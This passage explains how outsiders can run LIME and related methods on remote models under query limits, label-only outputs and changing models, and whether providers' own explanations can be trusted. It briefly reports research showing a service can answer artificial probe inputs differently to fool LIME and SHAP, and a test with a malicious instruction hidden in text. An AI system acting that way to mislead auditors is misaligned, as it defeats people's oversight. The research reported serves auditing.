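However, a provider may not be able to tell a user running LIME from someone copying the model. Magara and colleagues cite a defence called PRADA, which looks for unusual patterns of queries that may indicate copying. An honest user running LIME could plausibly trigger it by sending thousands of near-duplicates of one complaint, many of them ungrammatical. Paying for more queries would make the pattern more conspicuous.

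### Labels instead of probabilities

Suppose the provider of the spam filter labels a message spam if its score is above 0.55 and returns only the label. Of the eight messages that LIME can make from "free prize meeting", the filter now labels the full message, "free prize" and "free" as spam, and the other five as "not spam".

Spam counts as 1 and not spam as 0. Three of the four messages that contain "free" are spam and none of the other four are, so "free" gets a weight of 0.75. Two of the four messages with "prize" are spam, compared with one of the four without it, so its weight is 0.25. One of the four messages with "meeting" is spam, compared with two of the four without it, so its weight is −0.25. The intercept is zero.

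"Prize" and "meeting" now look equally strong, although their weights were 0.3 and −0.1 when fitted to probabilities. A weight fitted to labels depends on how often a word changes the label, and each of these words changes it in one case out of four. Each change counts the same, regardless of how far the score moves. Adding "prize" to "free meeting" raises the score from 0.5 to 0.9, far past the threshold, while adding "meeting" to "free" lowers it from 0.6 to 0.5, only just enough to cross it.

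The weights also depend on where the provider puts the threshold:

| What the service returns | free | prize | meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| A label, with spam above 0.45 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A label, with spam above 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| A label, with spam above 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A label, with spam above 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The filter's formula is the same in every row. A user who sees only labels usually doesn't know the threshold, and sending the eight messages again would return the same eight labels.

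The surrogate also fits the labels less well than it fits the probabilities. At a threshold of 0.55, it explains 73% of the variation in the labels, compared with 98% of the variation in the probabilities. The typical gap between filter and surrogate grows from 0.05 to 0.25. If LIME drew masks of this message at random, it would therefore need about 25 times as many queries with labels to reach the same standard error.

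Sometimes the label is the right thing to explain. A person whose message went to the spam folder may care only about what would have kept it out, and at a threshold of 0.55, adding "meeting" to a message that contains only "free" keeps it out. But labels hide changes in the score that don't cross the threshold. In the loan example, lowering the debt by 2,000 raised the applicant's estimated chance of repayment from 41% to 55%. If the bank lends only above 60%, it refuses both versions of the application, so debt seems not to matter.

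If every perturbation gets the same label, all the weights are zero and the explanation is empty. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021) adapts LIME to deal with this. The adapted version checks whether more than 10% of the perturbations get a positive answer, such as an approved loan. If not, it draws a new sample twice as large and changes at least one more feature in each perturbation. A user who started with 300 queries and succeeded on the third attempt would have sent 300 + 600 + 1,200 = 2,100 queries. The larger changes also make the explanation less local. As stated, the rule doesn't detect the opposite problem, a sample in which nearly every answer is positive.

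Some of the best-known services now withhold probabilities. For a language model, the useful number is the log probability, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to a token it produced. If the model had to answer "urgent" or "routine" immediately, LIME could explain the probability of "urgent". OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra doesn't provide log probabilities. Anthropic has a compatibility layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface use Claude models, but lists the layer's log probability field as always empty.

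The availability of log probabilities varies even among one company's models. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* warns that support for parameters differs by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one person quoted an error message that reasoning models don't support log probabilities, but confirmed that GPT-5.1 still returned some. A user who wants to run LIME on a language model therefore has to check first what that particular model returns.

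She could ask the model to state a probability, such as "82% urgent". That would give LIME a number, but the model generates that number as text, and it may not match how often the model would answer "urgent". LIME would then explain the stated percentage instead of the decision.

### Answers that vary

Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so a model may label the same complaint urgent on one query and routine on the next. Software can usually reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature, and Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject any value below 1. Anthropic's compatibility layer also ignores the seed, a number that some services use to make random choices repeatable.

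If the spam filter's answers varied in this way, eight queries would no longer be enough to determine the explanation of "free prize meeting". Two runs of LIME with the same random seed could also produce different explanations, because the filter could answer the same perturbations differently. To reproduce an explanation exactly, the user has to save the filter's outputs.

Random labels nevertheless contain information that fixed labels lack. Suppose the filter labels each message spam with a probability equal to its score, so "free meeting" gets the spam label half the time. The average label for each message then approaches its score, and LIME's weights approach 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1, the same weights it would find if the service returned probabilities. The user doesn't need to repeat every message a set number of times, because the regression averages over all the answers.

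But she needs many more queries, because a random label for each message raises the typical gap between output and surrogate from 0.05 to about 0.36. By the standard error formula, 2s / √N, estimating each weight to within 0.01 would take about 5,300 queries, compared with 100 if the service returned probabilities. She can remove this restriction by paying for more queries. For the complaint, the gap can't exceed 0.5, so 5,000 queries give a standard error of at most 0.014 for each word. Halving that error would take 20,000 queries, or $40 of input on Opus 5.5. A complaint of 1,000 tokens may contain several hundred different words, and most of their weights could well be too small to detect at that price.

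For a reasoning model, counting labels across repeated attempts may even be better than having log probabilities. The model's reasoning may already have determined the label before it writes the final word, so the probability of "urgent" may be close to 1 even though different reasoning on another attempt might lead just as firmly to "routine". The share of attempts that end in "urgent" reflects this variation in the reasoning.

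### Inputs that the user cannot edit

LIME assumes the user can turn every mask into an input. In Le Merrer and Trédan's example, the Facebook user can add or delete an interest on her profile, but she can't honestly change her age or undo what she clicked on last year. Her changes may also become part of the record the next decision depends on, so her second query may start from a different profile than the first.

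A feature that stays the same in every query gets no weight of its own, because its effect becomes part of the intercept. Suppose the word "free" is part of the sender's name and the user can't remove it. Only four messages are left, and the filter's scores for them are 0.9, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.6. Least squares gives

g = 0.6 + 0.4 prize − 0.1 meeting

This surrogate matches all four scores exactly, so R² is 1, but the explanation omits the word with the largest effect. Another 5,000 queries about the same four messages wouldn't add it, and the user couldn't detect the omission from the fit.

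When one person can't change a feature, a group of people who differ in it may be able to test its effect. Le Merrer and Trédan mention that associations test a nightclub bouncer for discrimination by sending several people who differ only in the attribute in question. This can work for a single feature, but LIME would need a matching person for every mask it drew.

Even a service that accepts any input may not give useful answers. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues showed that a service can answer artificial inputs differently from real ones, so that both methods give misleading explanations of how it treats real people.

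### A model that changes between queries

LIME fits one surrogate to all N outputs, which makes sense only if they come from the same model. The model's owner can keep a copy and query it for as long as she likes, but a remote user depends on the provider to keep the model unchanged.

Providers sometimes alter a model without changing its name. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how they processed images and advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations. An explanation generated the day before for a model's output on an image might no longer apply. The name "chat-latest" always refers to a recent ChatGPT model, and OpenAI moved it to a new version on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November. OpenAI recommends that customers use other models in finished products.

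OpenAI announced all these changes, so a user who follows the announcements can repeat her queries. Some services also offer fixed versions. OpenAI lists GPT-4o under dated names, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". The only version it lists for GPT-6 Astra has the same undated name as the model, so the name wouldn't reveal a change if there were one. A refused loan applicant is in a weaker position, since a bank probably wouldn't tell her when it retrains its credit model.

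The damage depends on the order of the queries. Suppose a user sends the eight spam messages in the order of the earlier table, with the four that contain "free" first. Halfway through, the provider changes the filter so that every score rises by 0.1. Only the messages without "free" get the higher scores, so LIME attributes the increase to the word's absence and lowers its weight from 0.6 to 0.5. Shuffling the messages would usually have spread the change across all three words as extra noise.

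All the queries for the complaint may take only a couple of minutes, so the model is unlikely to be updated partway through. An update is more likely if the user has to spread her queries over weeks, for instance because she reaches a monthly spending cap. If she wants a more precise explanation next month, she can combine new outputs with the old ones only if the model is still the same.

### Tables without training data

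For tabular data, LIME takes both its trial values and its bin boundaries from the training data, which an outsider rarely has. If the service applies rules written by people, there may never have been any training data.

Geada and colleagues replace both uses. To perturb a number, they draw from a bell curve centred on the original value, with a standard deviation of 1% of that value. For an income of 30,000, about 95% of the perturbations lie between 29,400 and 30,600. Standard LIME samples incomes from the whole range of the training data, so these perturbations are much more local. But a bank's model may respond very little to a difference of 600, and if the service returns only labels, nearly all the perturbations may get the same label.

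The 1% rule also works badly for counts. For an applicant with no missed payments, the count would stay at zero in every perturbation, because 1% of zero is zero, and LIME would assign the column no weight. For an applicant with three missed payments, the rule would produce values such as 2.97, which an ordinary application form would reject.

Instead of bins, Geada and colleagues use a formula that, as printed, records only whether a number differs from the original, not whether it rose or fell. If a model's score rises steadily with income, the effects of increases and decreases would roughly cancel out, and income could get a weight near zero. The researchers report good results on standard benchmarks for automated decision services, but these two rules could still mislead a user with such a model.

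An alternative is to find data about similar people. Magara and colleagues note that LIME's default bins depend only on the data the user supplies and contain no information about the model. In their experiments on copying tabular models, bins calculated from an outsider's data were about as useful as the service's own, and a small sample gave most of the benefit. This is encouraging for explanation too, although the experiments measured how well the copies matched the originals, not whether the explanations were right.

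The outsider in those experiments also had an advantage, since her data came from the same datasets as the training data. A loan applicant might have to use public income statistics, which describe the whole population rather than the bank's customers. Suppose the lowest quarter of incomes ends at 22,000 among the bank's applicants and at 28,000 in the public data. An applicant who earns 25,000 would be in the second quarter by the bank's figures and in the lowest by the public ones. The bank's explanation and hers would then compare her with different groups of people, even though both explain the same model's decision.

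## Can an explanation be made with fewer queries, or none?

A user can sometimes get a usable explanation from a few dozen queries instead of LIME's default 5,000. Someone who has a record of the model's past decisions can get one without querying the model. Each shortcut relies on an assumption, such as that only a few sentences of a document matter. If the assumption is wrong, the explanation may be wrong too, and a user with few queries has little chance of noticing.

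### Choosing better perturbations

LIME draws its masks at random, so some of them add little to what earlier ones have shown. BayesLIME, which estimates how many more queries an explanation needs, can also help choose them. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, call this focused sampling. The user sends a small random batch and fits a surrogate. The software then generates a pool of candidate masks and, before sending any, calculates how uncertain the surrogate's prediction is for each one:

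variance(z) = s² · (1 + zᵀVz) · N / (N − 2)

Here z is a candidate mask, s² measures how badly the surrogate fits the outputs so far, and N is the number of queries already sent. V is a matrix that measures how loosely the earlier masks constrain the weights. The software is more likely to send candidates with higher variance. After each batch, it refits the surrogate and repeats the process.

The spam filter shows why this helps. Least squares on the outputs for the full message, "free", "prize" and the empty message gave "meeting" a weight of +0.1, which has the wrong sign. In the simplest version of the formula, the factor in brackets is 8 for the message "meeting" and 4 for each of the other three unsent messages. The user therefore sends "meeting" next, and the filter returns 0.0. Least squares on all five outputs gives a weight of −0.025, which has the right sign but is only a quarter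 the size of the true effect.

V depends only on which masks the user has sent. The model's outputs affect s², but s² scales every candidate's variance by the same factor. A user could therefore plan nearly all the masks beforehand and send them in a single discounted batch.

Slack and colleagues tested focused sampling on 100 photographs of French bulldogs, each divided into 20 patches, using the image classifier VGG16. BayesLIME's own estimate of the surrogate's error settled within a couple of hundred queries with focused sampling, but took more than 1,000 with random sampling. A settled error estimate is weaker evidence than agreement with the weights from a very large sample. In the paper's introduction, they claim a smaller speed-up, of at most a factor of 2.

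BayesLIME also gives each weight a range, which helps someone who must stop querying early. With 100 perturbations, the 95% ranges contained the weight computed from 10,000 perturbations 91% to 97% of the time, depending on the data. For one defendant in COMPAS, a dataset about rearrest, the ranges overlapped so much after 100 perturbations that no feature was clearly the most important, but after 2,000 perturbations, being female clearly was.

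*GLIME* removes a different kind of waste. LIME hides each image patch with probability one half and then gives heavily damaged images a low weight. One version of GLIME, called GLIME-Binomial, builds the kernel into the sampling instead. It keeps each patch with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−1/σ²))

and weights all the perturbations equally. Both procedures approach the same explanation as N grows. At a kernel width σ of 1, the probability is 0.73, so an image with 20 patches loses about five of them. With coin tosses and the same kernel, 5,000 perturbations would have an effective sample size of only about 104. GLIME-Binomial should therefore reach similar precision with roughly 100 queries.

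The saving is large only when the kernel is narrow. The default weights in LIME's software fall so slowly with distance that few queries are wasted.

The published comparison probably makes the gain look bigger than it is. On 100 ImageNet photographs, with a kernel width of 0.25, the top 20 patches from two runs of LIME had an agreement score of about 0.4 out of 1 after 2,000 perturbations. GLIME was stable after 200 to 400. But *GLIME* uses the straight-line distance between masks in its kernel, which makes a width of 0.25 far narrower than it is in LIME's software. By the formula above, the chance of hiding a given patch would be about one in nine million. If the experiment followed that formula, nearly all of GLIME-Binomial's queries were the unaltered photograph, and its runs would agree because their queries were nearly identical. The tests at larger widths are more informative, and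 GLIME-Binomial needed fewer samples there too.

Another version, GLIME-Gauss, makes small random changes to the input's numbers instead of hiding parts of the input. It was also stable after 200 to 400 samples. It explains how the model responds to these small changes, which seldom alter a label, so it would reveal very little about a service that returns hard labels.

### Explaining sentences before words

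A surrogate for sentences has far fewer unknown weights than a surrogate for words. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses this in a framework called MExGen, which first gives every sentence a weight. It then splits the most important sentences into phrases or words, leaves the others whole, and fits a new surrogate. In the summarisation tests, it split at most three sentences per article.

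C-LIME, the version of MExGen closest to LIME, sends the model ten perturbations per unit (a sentence, phrase or word). It alters only a few units at a time, at most two or three in the experiments, to keep the perturbations close to the original.

Suppose the complaint from the earlier price example has 40 sentences. C-LIME would send 400 queries to weight them. If it then split three sentences into four phrases each, the second round would have 49 units and take 490 queries. The total of 890 queries is 82% below LIME's default, but the bill would fall by only about two-thirds because each of these queries contains nearly the whole complaint, while LIME's contain about half of it.

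MExGen also handles outputs that are neither a label nor a probability, such as a summary. If the service returns token probabilities, the user can fit the surrogate to the average log probability of the original summary, given the altered article. She may need probabilities for the model's entire vocabulary, because altering the article can make the original words very unlikely. Without probabilities, she can have the model summarize the altered article and use a second language model on her own computer to measure how similar the new summary is to the original, so the comparison uses no extra queries. If the service answers partly at random, two summaries of the same unaltered article will differ, which adds noise.

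Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared C-LIME with leave-one-out, which removes each unit once, and with PartitionSHAP, the SHAP package's default method for text. They allowed PartitionSHAP at least as many queries as C-LIME. Each score below measures how much the model's output changed as they removed the 20% of tokens that a method ranked highest. Higher scores are better, but only scores in the same row are comparable.

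| Model and task | C-LIME | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBart, one-sentence news summaries | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| DistilBart, longer news summaries | 13.5 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| Flan-UL2, one-sentence news summaries | 21.3 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| Flan-UL2, longer news summaries | 31.7 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Flan-T5-Large, questions about a paragraph | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

C-LIME clearly outperforms PartitionSHAP for DistilBart, but by only about one point for Flan-UL2, the only model that the researchers queried through an API and scored from its text alone. Some of the gain comes from altering only a few units at a time. On DistilBart's one-sentence summaries, C-LIME also outperformed ordinary LIME sampling that used the same units and at least as many queries.

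Leave-one-out takes about a tenth of C-LIME's queries and reached between 86% and 98% of its score. Someone with 50 queries and a complaint of 40 sentences could reasonably start with it. However, it can miss information that is repeated. If two sentences both mention a gas leak, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged, and both will then get a weight of zero. C-LIME sometimes removes both at once, so it can detect their combined effect.

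In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, more people thought explanations reflected how the model worked when they were based on text similarity than when they were based on log probabilities. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that explanations may sometimes be no worse when only the model's text is available. But the survey measured which explanations people found convincing, and a convincing explanation can still be unfaithful.

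Starting with sentences can hide strong effects that cancel each other out. If one half of a sentence makes the complaint look urgent and the other half makes it look routine, the sentence may get a weight near zero, and MExGen would then never split it.

The choice of groups matters for images too. *ShapBPT* (2026) divides a picture into regions that follow its content. With the same number of queries, these regions gave better explanations on 574 images than regions that ignore the content. The model in that test was a formula returning the visible share of an object's pixels. Regions that follow the object's outline suit such a formula unusually well, so the advantage could be smaller for a real classifier.

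### A few dozen queries for a long article

A language model that answers a question about a long article often relies on only a few of its sentences. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses this to find which sentences led to a particular statement. It removes random sets of sentences, records the probability that the model would still produce the original statement, and then fits a weighted sum with Lasso.

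In one example, ContextCite sent the model 32 altered versions of an article with 98 sentences. Least squares would need at least 99 versions to determine the weights. Lasso can work with fewer because it favors solutions in which few sentences matter, and 32 outputs can be enough to rule out most of the alternatives. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which reuses the procedure, gives the same reason for choosing Lasso.

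ContextCite fits a weighted sum to the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), rather than to the probability p itself. Suppose removing one sentence lowers the probability of a statement from 0.999 to 0.9, and then removing another lowers it to 0.075. Judged by probability, the second sentence seems to matter eight times as much. But each removal divides the odds by 111, so the two effects are equal in log-odds and a weighted sum describes them exactly. The conversion therefore reduces the misfit that would otherwise call for more queries.

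Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, two language models whose weights are public. They used up to 1,000 examples each of summarising news articles and answering questions from one or more documents. With 32 queries, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, which needs a query for every sentence, and also beat methods that use the model's attention weights or gradients. Using 64, 128 or 256 queries could improve the results. When the researchers hid a malicious instruction in the text, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential part more than 95% of the time.

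These tasks suit the method because few sentences matter in each. If a summary drew a little on each of 60 sentences, 32 queries would be too few to estimate a weight for each, and Lasso would probably drop many that contributed.

Access is the bigger obstacle for an outsider. ContextCite requires the service to return the probability of a statement that the user supplies, even when the altered article would lead the model to write something else. It can't run as designed on GPT-6 Astra or any other model whose provider withholds log probabilities. A user could fit Lasso to the labels "urgent" and "routine" instead, but if the labels vary at random, 32 of them contain much less information than 32 probabilities. By the formula given earlier, the standard error of a single weight could be about 0.18, enough to hide all but the largest effects.

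She could also query a smaller model that she runs herself and use its explanation as a guide to the larger one. *AttriBoT* (2024) tests such stand-ins as a way to save computation and finds that smaller stand-ins give explanations less faithful to the target model. A remote user would need no paid queries with a stand-in, but like the second lender in the loan example, it is a different model.

### Finding words that work together

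ContextCite and LIME both save queries by leaving out interactions. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words one at a time give "never" and "fails" separate positive sentiment scores. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) looks for groups of words that matter together. It writes the model's output as a sum with one term for every possible group, and assumes that nearly all the terms are close to zero.

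For the spam filter, let a be +1 if the message contains "free" and −1 if it doesn't, and define b and c in the same way for "prize" and "meeting". The filter's formula then becomes

f = 0.45 + 0.3a + 0.15b − 0.05c + 0.05ab

Three words give eight possible terms, three of which are zero in this example. A text of 100 words has 2^100 possible terms, too many to test one by one. SPEX bases its masks on error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a garbled message. The pattern of outputs then indicates which groups of words matter. Every mask is fixed before the first query, so the user can send all the queries at once.

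With the paper's settings, the number of queries is 3,840 times the logarithm of the number of words. Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on movie reviews with DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and on two question-answering tasks with a version of Llama 3.2. SPEX reproduced the models' outputs up to about 20% more faithfully than methods that score words individually. The researchers also applied it to GPT-4o mini, a closed model.

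Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report that SPEX needs about 20,000 queries for 100 features, and that their method, *ProxySPEX*, needs roughly a tenth as many. They noticed that when a group of words matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too. In two tasks, more than 80% of the subgroups one word smaller than an important group were also important. ProxySPEX therefore queries the model on randomly masked inputs, fits many small decision trees to the outputs, and uses the trees to identify the important groups. Trees can find such patterns because they can split on one word and then on another in the same group.

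The filter that flags messages with exactly one of "invoice" and "urgent" breaks this assumption. Its formula is 0.5 − 0.5ab, where a and b now stand for those two words, so it has a term for the pair but none for either word alone. A tree gains nothing by splitting first on either word, so it may never find the pair. SPEX could still find the pair because it doesn't need the single-word terms.

ProxySPEX uses fewer queries than SPEX, but not fewer than LIME. Butler and colleagues used 2 to 8 times n · log2(n) masks, where n is the number of features, or 4,096 to 16,384 queries for a 256-word review. At equal budgets, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than Lasso on average. Its lead grew with the budget because Lasso has no term for a pair of features, however many queries it gets. SPEX was competitive with Lasso only at the larger budgets. A user with a few hundred queries is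 therefore probably better off with a simple weighted sum, even if features interact in the model.

The next table shows the number of queries each method uses for a text with 100 parts. The number for C-LIME covers a single round in which the parts are not split.

| Method | Queries for 100 parts | What the service must return | When the explanation is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 101 | Text is enough | Two parts repeat the same fact |
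| ContextCite | 32 to 256 in the tests | The probability of the original response | Many parts matter a little |
| C-LIME | 1,000 | Text is enough | An effect appears only when many parts change |
| LIME at its default | 5,000 | A probability or a label | Parts matter mainly in combination |
| ProxySPEX | About 1,300 to 5,300 | A class score, or the probability of the original response | A pair matters but neither part does alone |
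| SPEX | About 20,000 | A class score, or the probability of the original response | Very many combinations matter |

The method that needs the fewest queries requires an output that some leading services don't provide. Among the methods that can work from text alone, leave-one-out needs the fewest queries, but it shows only the effect of removing a single part.

### Searching for one change within a fixed budget

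A user who doesn't need a weight for every part can ask for a single change that would have altered the answer. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024) designed CELL to find such changes for language models. It replaces parts of a prompt with other plausible words and looks for a version that gets a clearly different response, such as one that contradicts the original. The user sets the query budget in advance, and the search divides it between trying new parts of the prompt and further changing the parts that look promising.

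For the complaint, CELL might find that the model answers "routine" when "smell of gas" is changed to "smell of paint". CELL needs only the model's text responses and a way to score how much two responses differ, so it suits services that hide probabilities.

A contrast also needs no separate test of fidelity, since the user has seen the model give the other answer. If the model can answer the same prompt differently each time, she should repeat both prompts a few times to check that the change in wording caused the difference. One contrast doesn't show whether other changes, including smaller ones, would also have changed the answer. If she runs out of queries before finding a contrast, she has learned only that the changes she tried made no clear difference.

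For tables, a contrast of this kind is usually called a counterfactual. For the refused applicant, it might be that the bank would have lent to her if her debt had been 5,000 lower. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) describes DensityFlow, a method that uses its queries to train a local surrogate and then searches the surrogate for counterfactuals. On two datasets, it needed fewer queries than two methods that repeatedly query the black box to search for counterfactuals or check them. The share of counterfactuals that changed the black box's decision levelled off after a small number of training queries.

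That count covers only training and search. Before paying off 5,000 of debt, an applicant would also want to check that the bank's real model approves the altered application, because the surrogate's boundary between refusal and approval may be in the wrong place. This check would take one more query, if the bank allowed it.

### Paying for the queries in advance

Another way to explain a decision quickly is to train a second model to produce explanations. FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a neural network that takes an input and estimates the Shapley value of every feature in one pass. Training adjusts the network so that its estimates for many inputs fit the black box's outputs for masked versions of those inputs. It minimises the same weighted squared error as KernelSHAP, so it doesn't require computing exact Shapley values first.

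After training, a new explanation takes no queries beyond the one that produced the decision. But training requires the model's outputs for masked inputs. If collecting them takes a million queries, that is as many as LIME at its default would use on 200 explanations, so a bank that refuses 10,000 applicants a year would soon save queries. An applicant with one refusal would need far fewer queries with LIME, and she couldn't send a million anyway. This approach mostly suits the model's owner or a large customer with many decisions to explain.

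Abolfadl (2026), in *KONTOGRAPH*, timed explanations in a system that looks for money laundering in simulated instant payments. The system had 200 milliseconds to reach and explain a decision. Searching through perturbations for an explanation took a median of 575.6 milliseconds. A model trained to imitate the results of that search took 2.38 milliseconds, 241 times faster.

The quality of the fast explanations is unknown. The two methods' top-five lists overlapped by 90%, but the median payment had only one connection to rank, and with only one connection the lists always match. Abolfadl points this out and reports the comparison as a null result.

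A trained explainer also goes out of date when the model changes. In the same system, just converting a decision-tree model to another file format altered 0.26% of its decisions and raised the number of alerts by 12%. An explainer trained on the original would not reflect those changes. The model's owner can retrain the explainer with new queries, but an outsider first has to find out that the model has changed.

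### Using only past decisions

Cohort Shapley, which Mase, Owen and Seiler proposed in 2019, sends no queries. It needs a file of past inputs and the decisions they received. For f(S), the model's output in ordinary SHAP, it substitutes

v(S) = the average decision among recorded people who match the applicant on every feature in S

and then applies the usual Shapley formula to these averages. For numerical features, the user has to decide what counts as a match, such as an income within 2,000 of the applicant's.

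Suppose a bank's model approves everyone with a high income and refuses everyone with a low one. It never receives the applicant's district. The records, which do include the district, cover ten people:

| Income | District | Applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | North | 4 | 0 |
| Low | South | 1 | 0 |
| High | North | 1 | 1 |
| High | South | 4 | 4 |

One of the refused applicants has a low income and lives in the north. The average decision is 0.5 among all ten people, 0.2 among the five in the north, and 0 among the five with low incomes. It is also 0 among the four who match her on both. With two features, there are only two orders in which to add them:

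- **Income:** ½ · [(0 − 0.5) + (0 − 0.2)] = −0.35
- **District:** ½ · [(0.2 − 0.5) + (0 − 0)] = −0.15

The two values add up to −0.5, the difference between her outcome and the average. The model never uses district, but district still gets almost a third of the total because people in the north tend to have lower incomes and so are refused more often. Someone who could query the model with other incomes and districts would find that changing the district has no effect.

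Cohort Shapley therefore describes a pattern in the decisions, which can be what a regulator needs. Mase, Owen and Seiler later used the method on the COMPAS records to estimate how race was associated with individual defendants' risk scores, without access to the proprietary scoring program. They could do this whether or not race was one of the program's inputs. But finding an association wouldn't show that removing race from the inputs would change the scores.

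A method that works from existing records also needs only hard labels, because it averages them. It doesn't generate impossible inputs, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. Since every input in the file is real, a provider can't distort the explanation by treating artificial inputs differently from real ones. That protection depends on the file being complete and unfalsified, and the provider usually owns the file.

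The method also needs a lot of records. Even in a file of 100,000 people, many applicants may match nobody else on every one of 20 yes-or-no features, so the group average is just the applicant's own decision. Looser matching brings in more people, but they are less similar to the applicant. The refused applicant is unlikely to have such a file, although a regulator or a court might be able to obtain one.

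Features that always occur together can't be told apart, even with a complete file. If all five low-income applicants had lived in the north and all five high-income applicants in the south, income and district would each get a value of −0.25, and more records of the same kind would not change this. One query about a low-income applicant in the south and another about a high-income applicant in the north would show which feature the model uses.

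## Can users trust an explanation supplied by the service itself?

A bank can run LIME on its own model as often as it likes and send a refused applicant the result. The applicant then does not need to query the model herself, but she has to trust the bank to report the result honestly. She cannot tell from one decision and one explanation whether the bank is concealing its reasons.

Providers already have the tools to supply explanations. AlgorithmWatch's *“Explainable AI” doesn’t work for online services* mentions IBM's AI Explainability 360, a toolkit that organisations can apply to their own algorithms, and notes that Facebook and Google tell users why they are seeing an advertisement.

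### What European law requires

Under Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, a person can demand an explanation from whoever used a high-risk AI system to make a decision that seriously affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July a new law postponed the duties for high-risk systems, the *National Law Review* reported that month. The new date for credit scoring is 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so the delay may not cover it, and an applicant who relies on it before the new date may have to argue that it already applies.

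The General Data Protection Regulation already applies, and the leading judgment on how much explanation it requires is now the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy.

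The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling CK more than it already had. It had told her, among other things, that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court found this information insufficient, but CK had to go to court again to have the ruling enforced.

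The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible enough for her to contest the decision, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be adequate. A short list of weighted features from LIME would be concise enough, but it may not describe the principles actually applied, because LIME's surrogate model only imitates the original model's outputs.

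The Vienna court that referred the case also saw clear signs that the agency's information was untrue. The information CK received, including her score, indicated that her credit standing was very good, but the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. The court's expert therefore proposed that, besides CK's data and the formula, the agency disclose the scores it had calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after hers. These scores were meant to let her check the data and formula.

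A list like that could reveal other people's data or the agency's secrets. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, a company claiming trade secrecy must show the protected information to a court or supervisory authority, which then assesses the claim. The court or authority may therefore see evidence that the customer does not.

### Facebook's explanations of advertisements

An advertiser knows which users it asked Facebook to reach, so researchers can test Facebook's explanations by buying advertisements. *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, 2018) reports such a test of the "Why am I seeing this?" button beside each advertisement.

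The researchers wrote a browser extension that recorded advertisements and their explanations. Installed by 35 volunteers, it collected 26,173 different advertisements. The researchers then ran 135 campaigns of their own, aimed at the volunteers, with harmless advertisements for holidays in Saarbrücken or Nice. They mostly bid 25 euros per thousand showings, when Facebook suggested 7 or 8, to make sure that the volunteers saw the advertisements. At least one volunteer saw advertisements from 96 of the campaigns, which gave the researchers 254 explanations to compare with the settings they had chosen.

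A typical explanation gave one reason, such as an interest in a particular subject, followed by a sentence that started "There may be other reasons". It showed at most one of the attributes the researchers had targeted, however many there were. Facebook's choice depended on the type of attribute and on how many users had it, and it appeared to favour the most common, which is often the least informative. If 90% of users have one attribute and 1% have another, a user learns much more from the rare one about why the advertiser picked her. The researchers also warned that malicious advertisers could exploit this rule to keep a sensitive attribute out of the explanation.

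In the sentence about other reasons, Facebook sometimes listed attributes that the researchers had never chosen. Quartz reported that the sentence could include a location even when the researchers had set none. Andreou and colleagues called such explanations misleading rather than incorrect, because Facebook had written only that the advertiser "may" have used these attributes.

They also found that Facebook's Ad Preferences Page, where users can see what the company has inferred about them, left out information from data brokers. Brokers supplied 45% of the ready-made attributes that advertisers could target in the United States.

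The 35 volunteers were mostly colleagues and relatives of the researchers, so the study can't show how often an average user received a misleading explanation. It does show that Facebook's explanations at the time were not always complete, since one counterexample is enough to establish that. According to Quartz, Facebook replied that it tries to catch advertisers' attempts at concealment when it reviews advertisements before publication.

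These gaps did not come from a shortage of queries, because Facebook had a record of each advertiser's choices and did not need LIME to find them. One possible reason for keeping the explanations short is that a complete list of attributes might overwhelm a curious user, but a regulator looking for discrimination might need the whole list. Even a complete list would have explained only the advertiser's choices, not how Facebook's auction selected which users in the target group saw the advertisement.

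### The bouncer problem

A refused loan applicant doesn't control how the decision is made, so she can't compare the bank's explanation with the real reason. Le Merrer and Trédan asked what someone in her position could discover if the provider lied. They compare the provider to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour. Because this is illegal, he gives them a different reason that they are likely to accept.

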